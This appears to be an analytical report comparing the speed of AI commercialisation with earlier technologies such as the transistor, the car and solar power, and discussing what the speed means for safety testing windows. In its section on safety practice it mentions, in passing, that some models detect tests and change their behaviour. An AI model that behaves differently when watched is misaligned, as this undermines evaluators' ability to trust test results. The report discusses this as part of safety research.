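# How fast AI research becomes commercial products compared with earlier technologies, and what that speed does to safety work

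## What is being timed, and why it might matter for safety

Commercialisation is the process of turning a research result into a product that is sold or offered to the public. Economists have studied its speed for decades, mainly to learn when spending on science pays off. Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry argue that AI research reaches the public faster than earlier technologies did, and that this leaves developers too little time and too little reason to make their products safe. The British think tank BISI makes a typical version of this argument in its *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert review of the same name, where it describes "difficult trade-offs between speed-to-market and the thoroughness of safety testing".

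Whether the critics are right depends first on what "speed" means. A technology passes several milestones between the laboratory and everyday use, and it can reach some quickly and others slowly.

### From finding to widespread use

In the simplest account, a researcher makes a finding, someone turns it into a working invention, a company sells the first product based on it, and much of the public adopts it over the following years. Scholars have long complained that this is too neat, and real cases do return to earlier stages. According to *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals in information technology, relational databases went through nearly a decade of research before they became products, and many of those products then needed much more research before they were fast and reliable enough. The milestones still have at least rough dates, so an analyst can measure the time between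 any two of them.

The commercialisation lag is the time from a research finding or invention to the first publicly available product that depends on it. The product's subsequent spread among users, called diffusion, usually follows an S-shaped curve in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and eventually slows. According to *Qualifying threshold of take off stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (2019), which draws on the work of the sociologist Everett Rogers, the curve for a successful innovation tends to take off at about 10–25% of cumulative adoption. A first sale is therefore poor evidence of how many people use a product, and "widespread use" means little without a stated level, such as 20% of the product's eventual peak.

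Estimates of how long research takes to have an economic effect vary widely depending on which effect is measured. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019), a study of companies that supply the physics laboratory CERN, cites two earlier estimates. Mansfield put the average time from academic research to the first commercial product or process based on it at six to seven years. Adams put the time until research affects an industry's productivity at about twenty years.

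Whether technologies appear to be speeding up or slowing down can likewise depend on which interval is measured. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) divides the time science takes to improve people's lives into two gaps, one between science and invention and the other between invention and broad diffusion. It cites work by Comin and Mestieri, who found that new technologies now first appear in other countries sooner than they once did, but may take longer to spread widely within a country's population.

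Writers can easily mix these intervals without noticing. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), a study of how patents cite research on human-computer interaction, repeats two well-known examples of slow innovation. Engineers first built the computer mouse in 1965, but it became popular only in the 1990s. Researchers published multitouch, the technique behind modern touchscreens, in 1985, and it took 22 years to become a product. The mouse example measures the time to popularity, while the multitouch example measures the time to a product. The mouse took at most 19 years to become a product, since Apple sold the Macintosh with one in 1984. The study itself uses a third measure, the patent citation lag, which is the time between a paper's publication and a patent that cites it. Patents are convenient because they are plentiful and carry exact dates, but a company may file one well before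 it has anything to sell.

The measured time from AI research to commercial product varies greatly with the events chosen as the start and end. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its release came 64 years after Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, in 1958, and five and a half years after Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, in June 2017. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, less than a year before the release, and for a chatbot released today that gap can be a matter of weeks. Google was already running a transformer inside its search engine in late 2019, so the transformer's commercialisation lag, strictly defined, is under two and a half years.

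Even "the model's completion" is ambiguous, because developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, throughout its training. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that a clock can start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that closely resembles what the company ends up using.

All of these figures are correct. The 64 years are relevant to how long basic science takes to become useful, and the weeks are relevant to how much time anyone had to test the finished product. Comparing the time from the telephone's invention until half of households had one with the time from a chatbot's last checkpoint to its launch can't fairly show that technology has accelerated, because the two intervals cover different stages.

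### Slow cases and dead ones

Suppose the clocks do match. Two distortions can still make recent technology look faster than it is.

Suppose researchers publish ten findings in 2005 and ten more in 2020, and in each group five become products after two years and five after twelve. The average delay is seven years for both groups. An analyst looking in 2026 sees all ten products from the 2005 findings and correctly calculates an average of seven years. But the analyst sees only the five faster products from the 2020 findings, because the other five will not arrive until 2032. The analyst therefore calculates an average of two years for the newer findings and wrongly concludes that commercialisation has become more than three times as fast.

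This is right-censoring, a distortion that arises because recent research has not yet had time to show its slow outcomes. The usual remedy is to give both groups the same amount of time, say five years, and count the products that arrived within it. In the example, that gives five out of ten for each group, and the acceleration disappears. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* treats its own estimate of how much research reaches patents as a lower bound, because future patents may still cite the newer papers. Patent applications also typically take 18 to 36 months to enter public databases, according to *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (2026), which tracks technologies through preprints and patents. That delay is a large part of generative AI's short history.

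Timing only the technologies that succeeded creates survivorship bias. Suppose that four of ten inventions reach the market, after three, five, seven and nine years, and the other six never do. A historian who works backwards from the products finds only those four, with an average lag of six years. But an invention picked at random from the original ten had only a 40% chance of ever reaching the market. Timing the transformer while leaving out the many network designs that no product uses repeats the historian's mistake. The mistake matters most in comparisons where one side is more selective, such as when a list of AI's fastest successes is compared with a full record of older inventions.

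A finding that is slow to become a product looks the same in a table of data as one that never will, because neither has a product date. An analyst in 1975 could easily have put neural networks in the second group.

### What safety work consists of

Safety practice is the work that finds and reduces harm from a model: testing, training for safe behaviour, safeguards, monitoring and disclosure. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, do most of this work themselves, in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes these stages. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once its own staff start to use a model, the company tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and monitors it closely. At public release, the company adds protections against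 misuse at scale, and after release it responds to incidents.

Some tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the main areas of concern as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Other tests measure what a model tends to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety evaluation" for these. A tester might ask for self-harm instructions, or ask an innocent question that would be dangerous to answer wrongly, such as what dose of a drug to take, and then judge whether the response made harm more or less likely. Anthropic uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should address. Developers also bring in red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults.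 OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that, before launching GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 outside red teamers access to successive versions over several months.

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that itself tests models, lists a schedule for evaluations and conditions for halting development among the shared features. The company itself usually makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The people who can overrule the safety advice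 are therefore also responsible for the company's commercial results, which is one reason incentives matter here as well as time.

Outside evaluators include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), exceptions apply if a model has already been proven comparably safe or if a signatory fails to secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must also submit a safety report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public generally sees the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

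A company can speed up some safety testing by spending more, for example by running a standard set of test questions on more computers or hiring more red teamers. But when a test reveals a fault, somebody has to change the model or add a safeguard before testing again. A model with new abilities may also need tests that do not exist yet.

The testing window, the time evaluators have with a model or a near-final version before release, matters here. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, re-run failed tests or build scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. The argument assumes the same number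 of staff in short and long windows, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work. It leaves open how much a bigger team could make up for a short window. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the model may change so much during a long window that the evaluators have tested something other than what the company releases.

Some faults can be found only by running a model for a long time, however many people are looking. In a post, annawang gives the examples of how models behave in swarms, on very long tasks or with memory, and so suggests that any waiting period, a fixed minimum time before a model's further use, should perhaps grow as models become more capable. Extra days of the same tests may also teach evaluators little, because some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid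 Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the expert review.

Some dangers also arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before then. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* addresses an even earlier stage, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. For these harms, the relevant interval is the time between a model's first dangerous ability and its first serious test, regardless of when it is first sold.

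### Three links

The argument that rapid commercialization makes AI less safe depends on three claims: AI reaches the market faster than earlier technologies did, this speed reduces developers' time or incentive for safety work, and the lost safety work makes the products less safe. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true, so each needs its own evidence.

The evidence for the first link is historical and includes dates of inventions and first products, patent citation lags, and surveys of technology use. Right-censoring and survivorship bias distort this evidence. The claim that the lag between research and products is shortening also calls for some caution, because people have made it before. In 1999, *What Next?* gave ten years as the typical time for a research idea in computing to reach products, and added that the lag was "shortening because of the gold rush".

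The second link does not follow from the first. A company could turn a finding into a product within two years and spend six months of that on testing, while another could build on thirty-year-old science and test for a week. Incentives matter as well as time, since a developer with months to spare may see no profit in using them, and one in a hurry may fear for its reputation if a product does harm. Developers' own records, such as system cards and successive versions of their safety frameworks, show how long testing lasted and which promises changed. Economic models of races can show when a competitor would gain by cutting corners, but the results depend on the models' assumptions and cannot establish what any company did. Studies of deadlines are based on real behaviour, but in industries other than AI.

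The third link needs testing because safety work protects people only if somebody acts on it, and there is little public evidence that anyone does. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, reviewed 449 outside evaluations of frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154, or 86%, had drawn no specific and proportionate public response from the company concerned. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding, so the count missed unpublicized fixes and the true rate of inaction is probably lower. If the true rate is anywhere near 86%, a longer testing window would change little by itself.

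The third link arguably also runs the other way. OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models early and often so that faults appear in real use while the models are still weak enough for the faults to be tolerable. On this view, some safety work can only happen after release, so delaying release delays that work. Some models behave differently when they are being tested, which lends the view some support. But it also assumes that the early faults are small and that developers fix them before the next model arrives. Both assumptions can be tested against incident records and the experience of industries that let products onto the market sooner and watched what happened.

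## How long earlier technologies took to reach the market

Whether AI research reaches the market unusually fast depends on how long other research takes. Two careful studies give very different figures, seven years and 32 years, largely because they measured different intervals.

### Seven years to a first sale

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, took a random sample of 76 major US firms in seven industries: information processing, electrical equipment, chemicals, instruments, drugs, metals and oil. He asked each firm's research executives which of the products and processes it introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have come at least a year later without academic research from the previous 15 years. These made up about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes. For each one, Mansfield collected the time from the academic finding to the first commercial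 introduction. Where an innovation needed several findings, he counted from the last one.

The mean lag was 7.0 years. Its standard error was about 0.6, so the true mean for firms of this kind was probably between 5.8 and 8.2 years. Instruments had the shortest lag, at 4.2 years, followed by electrical equipment (5.3), chemicals (6.8), information processing (7.0), drugs (8.8) and metals (9.8). The oil firms supplied too few reliable dates to calculate a mean.

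Two of Mansfield's rules shorten the mean lag. Starting from the last finding leaves out the time between earlier findings and that one. The 15-year limit excludes the slowest cases. Suppose five products took 3, 5, 7, 13 and 22 years. Their mean lag is 10 years, but a survey with a 15-year limit would omit the last product and give a mean of 7. Mansfield knew this, and mentions critics in the drug industry who thought 15 years too short. He wanted a cautious estimate of society's return on research spending, and benefits that arrive decades later add little to such an estimate.

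Larger firms tended to be slower. Mansfield fitted this formula to the firms' average lags:

lag in years = 5.72 + 0.38 × (1985 sales in billions of dollars) + 5.68 (for metals firms only)

The formula gives 5.72 + 0.19, or about 5.9 years, for a firm with sales of $500 million, and 5.72 + 3.80, or about 9.5 years, for one with sales of $10 billion. For a metals firm with sales of $10 billion it gives 15.2 years, which is impossible because the survey excluded every lag above 15 years. The formula is evidently a rough guide. Size and the metals industry together explain only 30% of the variation between firms, and the sample included only six metals firms. Mansfield suggests that development often takes longer in a big company, and that some small firms exist to commercialise academic results.

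An earlier study by Gellman Associates, which Mansfield cites, found almost the same average, 7.2 years, for innovations from 1953–73 that came out of academic research. Gellman set no 15-year limit, but the similar averages don't show that the limit has little effect, because the studies also differed in the size of the firms they covered. Firms with fewer than 100 employees introduced almost 60% of Gellman's academic innovations, while Mansfield surveyed only major firms. If small firms are quicker, their speed could have offset the slow cases that Gellman included.

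In an update, Mansfield (1998) surveyed 77 major firms about the years 1986–94, replacing the oil industry with machinery. Industry relied on recent academic research about as much as before, but the lag was significantly shorter. The 15-year limit can't explain the fall, because it applied in both surveys. The change of industries might explain some of it. Dropping oil made no difference, because oil had contributed nothing to the earlier average, but adding machinery could have lowered the average if those firms were quick.

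### Thirty-two years to widespread use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, timed 13 technologies from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use (or, for power generation, installed capacity) reached 20% of its peak. The median time was 32 years. The LCD television was fastest at 20 years and the car slowest at 69.

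The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, against 27 for the nine consumer and energy-using products. Likely reasons, according to Gross and colleagues, are that power stations last for decades, so their owners replace them slowly, and that engineers need time to scale up a new design. Products that replaced an existing one also spread faster than products that had to create a market, with medians of 27 and 35.5 years, though these groups are very small.

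The first sale came about halfway along. The median time from invention to market introduction was 18 years, and the median from there to widespread use was also 18. (The medians of two parts need not add up to the median of the whole.)

The car took 69 years largely because the end point was set at a fifth of the highest number of household vehicles in the data. Americans reached that high of 258 million in 2014 and first had a fifth as many in 1954, when the car was no longer a novelty. Sources also differ on when cars were first sold. Gross and colleagues use 1908, when Ford began producing the Model T, while Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, put the start of the US car market in 1890. Counting from the car's invention in 1885, the commercialisation lag is 23 years using the first date and five using the second.

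The start and end dates for solar power are also open to dispute. Gross and colleagues start in 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a silicon solar cell, although scientists had established the underlying effect in the 1870s. The study puts market introduction in 1991 because it includes only commercial units that fed the German grid, but Bell was using the cells to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955. Depending on the dates chosen, solar power took one year, 37 years or more than a century to come into use.

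All 13 technologies succeeded, so the median excludes inventions that failed. Several were still spreading when the study ended. Their peaks will be higher than the ones Gross and colleagues could use, so the true time to 20% of the peak will be longer. The study lists LED lights at 24 years, although they made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not reached the threshold.

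### Thirty years to market, and fourteen more

Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied 30 consumer and industrial products that each created a new market. The products were sold in the United States over 150 years and ranged from the sewing machine to the compact disc player. According to Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, these products took an average of 30 years from invention to commercialisation and 14 more before sales took off. *Incubation of an industry*, which draws on Agarwal and Bayus and one other study, puts the time from invention to commercialisation at 26 to 28 years.

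Bayus and colleagues list the dates of commercialisation and take-off for the same 30 products. The average time between the two is about 14 years, but a few very slow products raise the average. Just over half took off within ten years, while the electric blanket took 37. Agarwal and Bayus think sales usually stay low at first because early versions of a product are primitive, and rise once competitors enter the market and improve it.

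The vacuum cleaner went on sale in 1911, and its sales took off 23 years later. Bayus and colleagues remark that anyone compiling their list in 1925 would have considered it a failure. Their sample includes products that looked like failures for years, which slightly reduces its survivorship bias, but it still excludes products that never succeeded.

### Some well-known cases

Individual findings can move much faster or more slowly than these averages. The table gives the time to the first product in six cases.

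| Technology | Finding or invention | First product | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Theodore Maiman operates the first one, 1960 | Lasers for laboratories, 1961 | 1 year |
| World Wide Web | Tim Berners-Lee proposes it at CERN, 1989 | Free public release, 1991 | 2 years |
| Recombinant insulin | Genetically altered bacteria produce human insulin, 1978 | Humulin, 1982 | 4 years |
| Transistor | Bell Laboratories demonstrates it, December 1947 | Hearing aids, around the start of 1953 | 5 years |
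| CRISPR therapy | Researchers show that the system can cut chosen DNA, 2012 | Casgevy, for two blood disorders, approved in 2023 | 11 years |
| Genetically modified seeds | Scientific breakthrough, about 1977 | First sales, 1995 | 18 years |

The seed dates come from Maryland Smith Research (2018), the University of Maryland business school's research news service.

Each lag depends on where the count starts. The laser's lag would be 44 years if counted from 1917, when Albert Einstein described the physics behind it. CRISPR's could be counted from 1987, when Japanese researchers first reported the odd DNA repeats now known by that name. The first product may also be limited. According to *What made the last century's great innovations possible?* in Science News, the earliest transistors were hard to manufacture and unsuitable for many uses. Companies could not make a dependable version until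 the mid-1950s, and the design in nearly all of today's chips dates from 1959. Shoppers were unlikely to encounter a laser before supermarkets began scanning barcodes in 1974.

A product can also reach the market quickly after a long period of research. Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech brought their COVID-19 vaccines into large-scale use within about a year, but, according to Science News, they were building on many years of research.

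### What filled the time

A long lag is weak evidence that a technology had a long trial before it could hurt many people, because delays were mostly for other reasons. Medicines come closest to having had such a trial, since the law requires companies to test them before sale.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied the time between a product's completion and its first substantial sales, which they call incubation time. Their explanations for it include inventors without money, missing suppliers and distributors, high prices, and large firms that held a product back to protect an older one. Some products also had to wait for things they depended on, such as transmission towers for mobile phones and recorded tapes for video recorders. Legal testing requirements are only one of the many explanations they list.

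The dishwasher had the longest incubation time in the study, at 23 years. It needed special soap, a more convenient rack, and households willing to change how they shared out the washing-up, none of which was safety work. A slow start may still have protected people, since a fault in a product with few buyers harms few people before somebody notices it. Critics of fast AI releases can fairly say that this accidental protection disappears when a product reaches millions of people at once, but not that earlier industries generally spent their seven or 30 years on testing.

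### Whether the lags have shortened

If technology in general has been speeding up, a short lag for AI may just continue that trend. Kohli and colleagues tested for such a speed-up using 32 household products launched in the United States between 1908 and 1983. The mean incubation time, measured from the last patent before launch to the year of the first substantial sales, was 8.3 years, and the median was 7.

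The correlation between incubation time and launch year was 0.02, effectively zero. Some of the newest products took longer than average to launch: 17 years for the video recorder, 14 for the compact disc player, and 13 each for the personal computer and the mobile phone. Kohli and colleagues looked back from products that had already launched, so right-censoring doesn't explain this result. But patents only roughly date when a product is finished, and errors in those dates could have hidden a modest trend.

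The time from launch to peak sales did fall, with a correlation of −0.61 between that interval and launch year. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sales data ended in 1992. A product launched in 1975 could show a rise of at most about 17 years, whereas the dishwasher, launched in 1912, took 49 years to peak. Four of the newest products had not peaked by 1992, so their time to peak could not be measured.

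Sales take-off is a somewhat better test. In the dates from Bayus and colleagues, the 15 products commercialised before 1946 took an average of 19 years to take off, while the 12 commercialised from 1946 to 1974 took about 10. Each of those 12 had at least 25 years to take off before the study that assembled the list appeared in 2002, so a fair comparison includes only the older products that took off within 25 years. Excluding the four that took longer lowers the older average to about 14 years and narrows the gap between the two groups from about nine years to about four.

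*Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) reports that recent consumer products took an average of only six years from introduction to take-off. In their review, Bento and Wilson cite this study as evidence of acceleration after the Second World War, but they also cite other studies that find none.

Bento and Wilson also timed 16 energy technologies, from the start of continuous commercial production until 2.5% of potential users had adopted them. The average was 22 years, with no clear trend towards shorter times. Any such trend can depend heavily on definitions. Wind power, for example, took 15 years on their preferred measure and 115 on the longest one, which counts early experiments in the 1890s.

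Products in the later 20th century probably caught on sooner after launch than earlier ones did, but the evidence that they also reached the market sooner is much weaker. Gellman's figure of 7.2 years and Mansfield's of 7.0 suggest that the time to market didn't change between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Kohli and colleagues found no change over a longer period, and only Mansfield's update suggests that the time to market fell. On these data, which stop in the mid-1990s, a general acceleration can't explain much of the speed at which AI research becomes products.

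### A fair baseline for AI

The table sets out the main figures with the interval that each one covers.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed, at most 15 years old | First commercial introduction | Mean 7.0 years |
| Kohli and colleagues | Last patent before launch | First substantial sales | Mean 8.3 years |
| Gross and colleagues | First laboratory prototype | Market introduction | Median 18 years |
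| Gross and colleagues | First laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | Median 32 years |
| Agarwal and Bayus | Invention | Commercialisation | Mean about 30 years |
| Agarwal and Bayus | Commercialisation | Sales take-off | Mean about 14 years |

Almost half of the 32 years that Gross and colleagues found comes after the product is already on sale, a period that Mansfield did not time. Their median time to market was still 18 years, against his mean of seven, and his 15-year limit accounts for much of that difference. Seven of the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied took longer than 15 years to reach the market, so a survey with his limit would have left them out. The remaining six took an average of 8.7 years. Gross and colleagues also chose major technologies such as nuclear power, while Mansfield's firms could count any new product or process that depended on recent research,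 however minor.

Different starting points also explain much of the difference between Agarwal and Bayus's 30 years and Kohli and colleagues' 8.3 years. The two lists share more than a dozen products, including the dishwasher and the personal computer. But Kohli and colleagues chose to count from the last patent before launch, which leaves out any earlier work that led to that patent.

Mansfield's figure for information processing, also seven years, is the closest historical match for the time from an AI finding to the first product that uses it. It covers 25 firms, more than any other industry in his sample. The figure is an average for products of 1975–85, and his update suggests that it would be somewhat lower for the early 1990s. It also describes research that began in universities and had to be transferred to companies. The transformer did not need that step because Google's own researchers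 invented it.

The transformer's lag of under two and a half years is about a third of the historical average, but the web took about as long to reach the public and the laser took less. All three are famous successes, so survivorship bias affects the comparison. To show that AI as a field is faster, a researcher would have to average the lags of many AI findings, including obscure ones, using Mansfield's rules for when a lag starts and ends and his 15-year limit. Patent citation lags come from larger samples, but they measure the time to a patent rather than to a sale.

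The 32 years are a baseline for how long AI products take to become common, not for how quickly research becomes a product. Even that comparison requires an estimate of the AI products' eventual peak, which nobody has seen yet.

Even a well-matched average can mislead when a field is growing quickly. In the earlier example of right-censoring, half of all findings took two years to reach the market and the rest took 12, for an average of seven. If the lags are the same but the field publishes ten findings in 2008 and 100 in 2018, then 50 products from the 2018 findings and five from the 2008 findings reach the market in 2020, with an average lag of only 2.9 years. The average is lower because there are far more recent findings than old ones, not because any finding moved faster. Mansfield's method of looking back from products has this weakness, and AI research has grown much faster than most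 of the fields he surveyed. An average calculated back from today's AI products would therefore be short even if each finding took as long to reach the market as it did in the 1980s.

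## How long AI research takes to reach patents, code and products

No one appears to have done an equivalent of Mansfield's survey for AI products. Researchers have instead timed AI papers using public records, mainly citations in patents and code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. AI research looks slow when measured by patents, with typical lags of a decade or more, but fast when measured by shared code or the dates of famous products.

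### Two hundred thousand papers

The largest count is in *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025), by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs and three European institutions. It covers about 200,000 papers from 1980 to 2022 in AI, computer vision, natural-language processing, data mining, databases and human-computer interaction.

Patents cite 7.1% of these papers, and 11.6% appear in code repositories, which are shared folders of software. For papers in top general science journals, the figures are 3.8% and 0.02%. AI papers are less likely than the rest to be cited in patents (4%) and more likely to appear in repositories (18%). The AI papers cited in patents received 29% of all academic citations to AI papers, about ten times as many per paper as the other AI papers.

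The researchers estimate that work in computer vision and language processing takes 10–15 years to reach patents and five years to reach GitHub repositories. Their figure for the general science journals is 30 years, which presumably refers to patents, since GitHub only opened in 2008.

These estimates come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. A paper that no patent has cited yet is like a patient who is still alive. Its lag is at least as long as its age, but nobody knows how much longer. Because of this right-censoring, leaving such papers out would bias the estimates towards short lags.

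Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, set out one such method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It gives the probability S(t) that a paper still has no patent citation t years after publication:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one bracket for each time, up to t, when one or more papers are first cited. In each bracket, n is the number of uncited papers the researchers can still follow at that time, and d is the number of those papers that are first cited then.

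Suppose a researcher tracks 100 papers, and ten receive their first patent citation in year two. Another 40 are too recent to follow any further, which leaves 50. Ten of those are first cited in year five. A simple count finds that patents cited 20% of the papers within five years. The Kaplan–Meier estimator instead multiplies the shares that remained uncited in year two (90 of 100) and year five (40 of 50). This gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so an estimated 28% were cited. The higher figure is fairer because the simple count treats the 40 recent papers as uncited through year five, although they were not followed that long.

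Septiandri and colleagues summarized the curve as a single lag, the time until half of all papers have reached a patent or repository. The total includes papers that never reach either. Unlike the average delay of the papers that succeed, this lag therefore grows when fewer papers succeed, even if each success comes as quickly as before.

The 200,000-paper study shares three authors with this one and may well measure delay the same way. If so, 10–15 years is the time until patents have cited half of a field's papers. That is a high threshold, and the 30 years for general science journals may mainly reflect how few of their papers patents ever cite. If the estimates instead cover only papers that patents cited, they measure real delays but leave out about 93% of the papers.

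### Why estimates run from three years to 17

Other patent studies give very different lags, largely because they measure to different events. The patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after it is filed, and a grant typically follows 24–30 months after filing. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes a Northwestern University study of nearly five million US patents and 32 million papers from all the natural sciences. On average, about six years passed between a paper and the application for a patent that directly cited it.

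*Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found a median lag of eight years across about 520,000 citations from European patents, measured to the patent's publication. *Scientific and Technological Developments in Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives a mean of 8.8 years, measured to the patent's grant. Subtracting the usual wait for publication or grant brings both figures down to about six and a half years, close to the Northwestern result.

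The European Research Council's *Assessing the Influence ERC funded Research Patented Inventions* (2023) reports a much shorter lag of 3.7 years from paper to patent filing, though elsewhere it gives 3.07 years for what seems to be the same interval. The projects in the sample began between 2008 and 2016, and the patent records were incomplete after 2018. Patents therefore had only about four years to cite a 2014 paper and appear fully in the data, so slower citations had little chance of being included in the average. Patents had cited work from 58% of the projects that began in 2008, but only 26% of those that began in 2016.

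*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* shows how much including recent papers can shorten the measured delay. The average time to the first patent citation was 7.5 years for all the human-computer interaction papers it studied, but 10.4 years for those from before 2000, which had had time to show their slow citations.

Their main figure, 10.5 years, instead measures the gap between each patent and every paper on human-computer interaction that it cites, so a much-cited paper counts many times. For example, 708 patents cite a 1985 paper on a multitouch tablet. If inventors take up an idea three years after the paper is published, and one patent a year then cites it until year 23, the time to the first citation is three years but the average gap is 13.

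Some of those citations only provide background. US law requires applicants to disclose all the relevant earlier work they know of, and Rose and colleagues found that patents from countries with such a rule cite papers less closely related to the invention. In the data on human-computer interaction, the papers that applicants cited were 11.8 years old on average, while those that patent examiners added were six years old.

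Citation studies also usually miss patents that researchers file on their own findings, which may be the fastest route from research to patent. These researchers often file before they publish, because a published paper can destroy the novelty that a patent requires, so the lag from paper to patent can be zero or negative. Holders of European Research Council grants reported 1,550 patent applications of their own, and only about 22% of these cited a paper from the same project. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before the paper came out.

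| Source | Papers | Interval | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | Projects it funded from 2008–16 | Paper to filing of a citing patent | Mean 3.7 years |
| Kellogg Insight | Natural sciences | Paper to application for a citing patent | Mean about 6 years |
| Rose and colleagues | All fields, European patents | Paper to publication of a citing patent | Median 8 years |
| *Scientific and Technological Developments in Brain-Computer Interfaces* | Brain-computer interfaces | Paper to grant of a citing patent | Mean 8.8 years |
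| *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* | Human-computer interaction | Paper to each US patent that cites it | Mean 10.5 years |
| *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* | Computer vision and language processing | Probably until patents have cited half of the papers | 10–15 years |

### AI against other fields

Comparing fields within one study avoids most of these problems, because the lag is measured the same way for each. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* found an average lag of 10 years in computer vision, 13 in language processing and 17 in "AI". It cites a figure of 14.4 years for science as a whole, from earlier work on the same patent data. On this evidence, AI research took about as long to reach patents as other science did.

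That result is weak evidence about current AI because its "AI" category includes only papers from two general conferences, IJCAI and AAAI. It leaves out NeurIPS and ICML, where much of the research behind today's systems appeared. IJCAI and AAAI date from 1969 and 1980, so patents can cite decades-old papers from them. The patents also stop at 2018, before companies had built much on large language models.

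The lag for human-computer interaction seemed to grow from about five years in 1989 to 10–15 years in 2014. Part of this increase arose because the field was young. CHI, the largest of the conferences, first met in 1982, so a 1989 patent could not cite a CHI paper more than seven years old, but later patents could. The field's youth doesn't explain the increase for science as a whole, where the average lag rose from about eight years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018.

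Computer science was the slowest of 12 fields in an earlier comparison. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004) measured how quickly research spread among the top 110 US universities between 1981 and 1999, using 2.4 million papers and the citations between them. It fitted a curve on which citations to a paper rise as other researchers learn of it, then decay as it ages. Citations peak after about 1/β years, where β is the annual rate of decay. The peak came after 1.75 years in physics, 2.85 in chemistry and 4.25 in computer science. The average was about 3.5 years.

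Publishing habits may explain much of the gap. The data covered journals, but computer scientists present much of their best work at conferences, often long before a journal version appears. When Adams and colleagues revised the study in 2006, they named publication delays as a main reason science spread faster in some industries than in others. Citations between papers also don't directly measure how quickly research reaches products.

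In this work, companies cited university papers after about 3.5 years, the same lag as between universities. The revised study puts both lags at about three years. Company scientists evidently learned of new academic work about as soon as other academics did, so if their patents and products came much later, it wasn't because they were slow to learn of the research.

### Responsible-AI research

Even with constant testing times, safety could fall behind if research on making AI safe reached products more slowly than research on making it capable. Septiandri and colleagues came closest to testing this. They studied 1,747 papers from 2015–22 on "responsible AI", meaning fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability, a field that overlaps only partly with safety practice. They used a language model to compare about 175,000 abstracts with a list of 25 keywords, partly drawn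 from a US government framework on AI risk, and kept the closest 1%.

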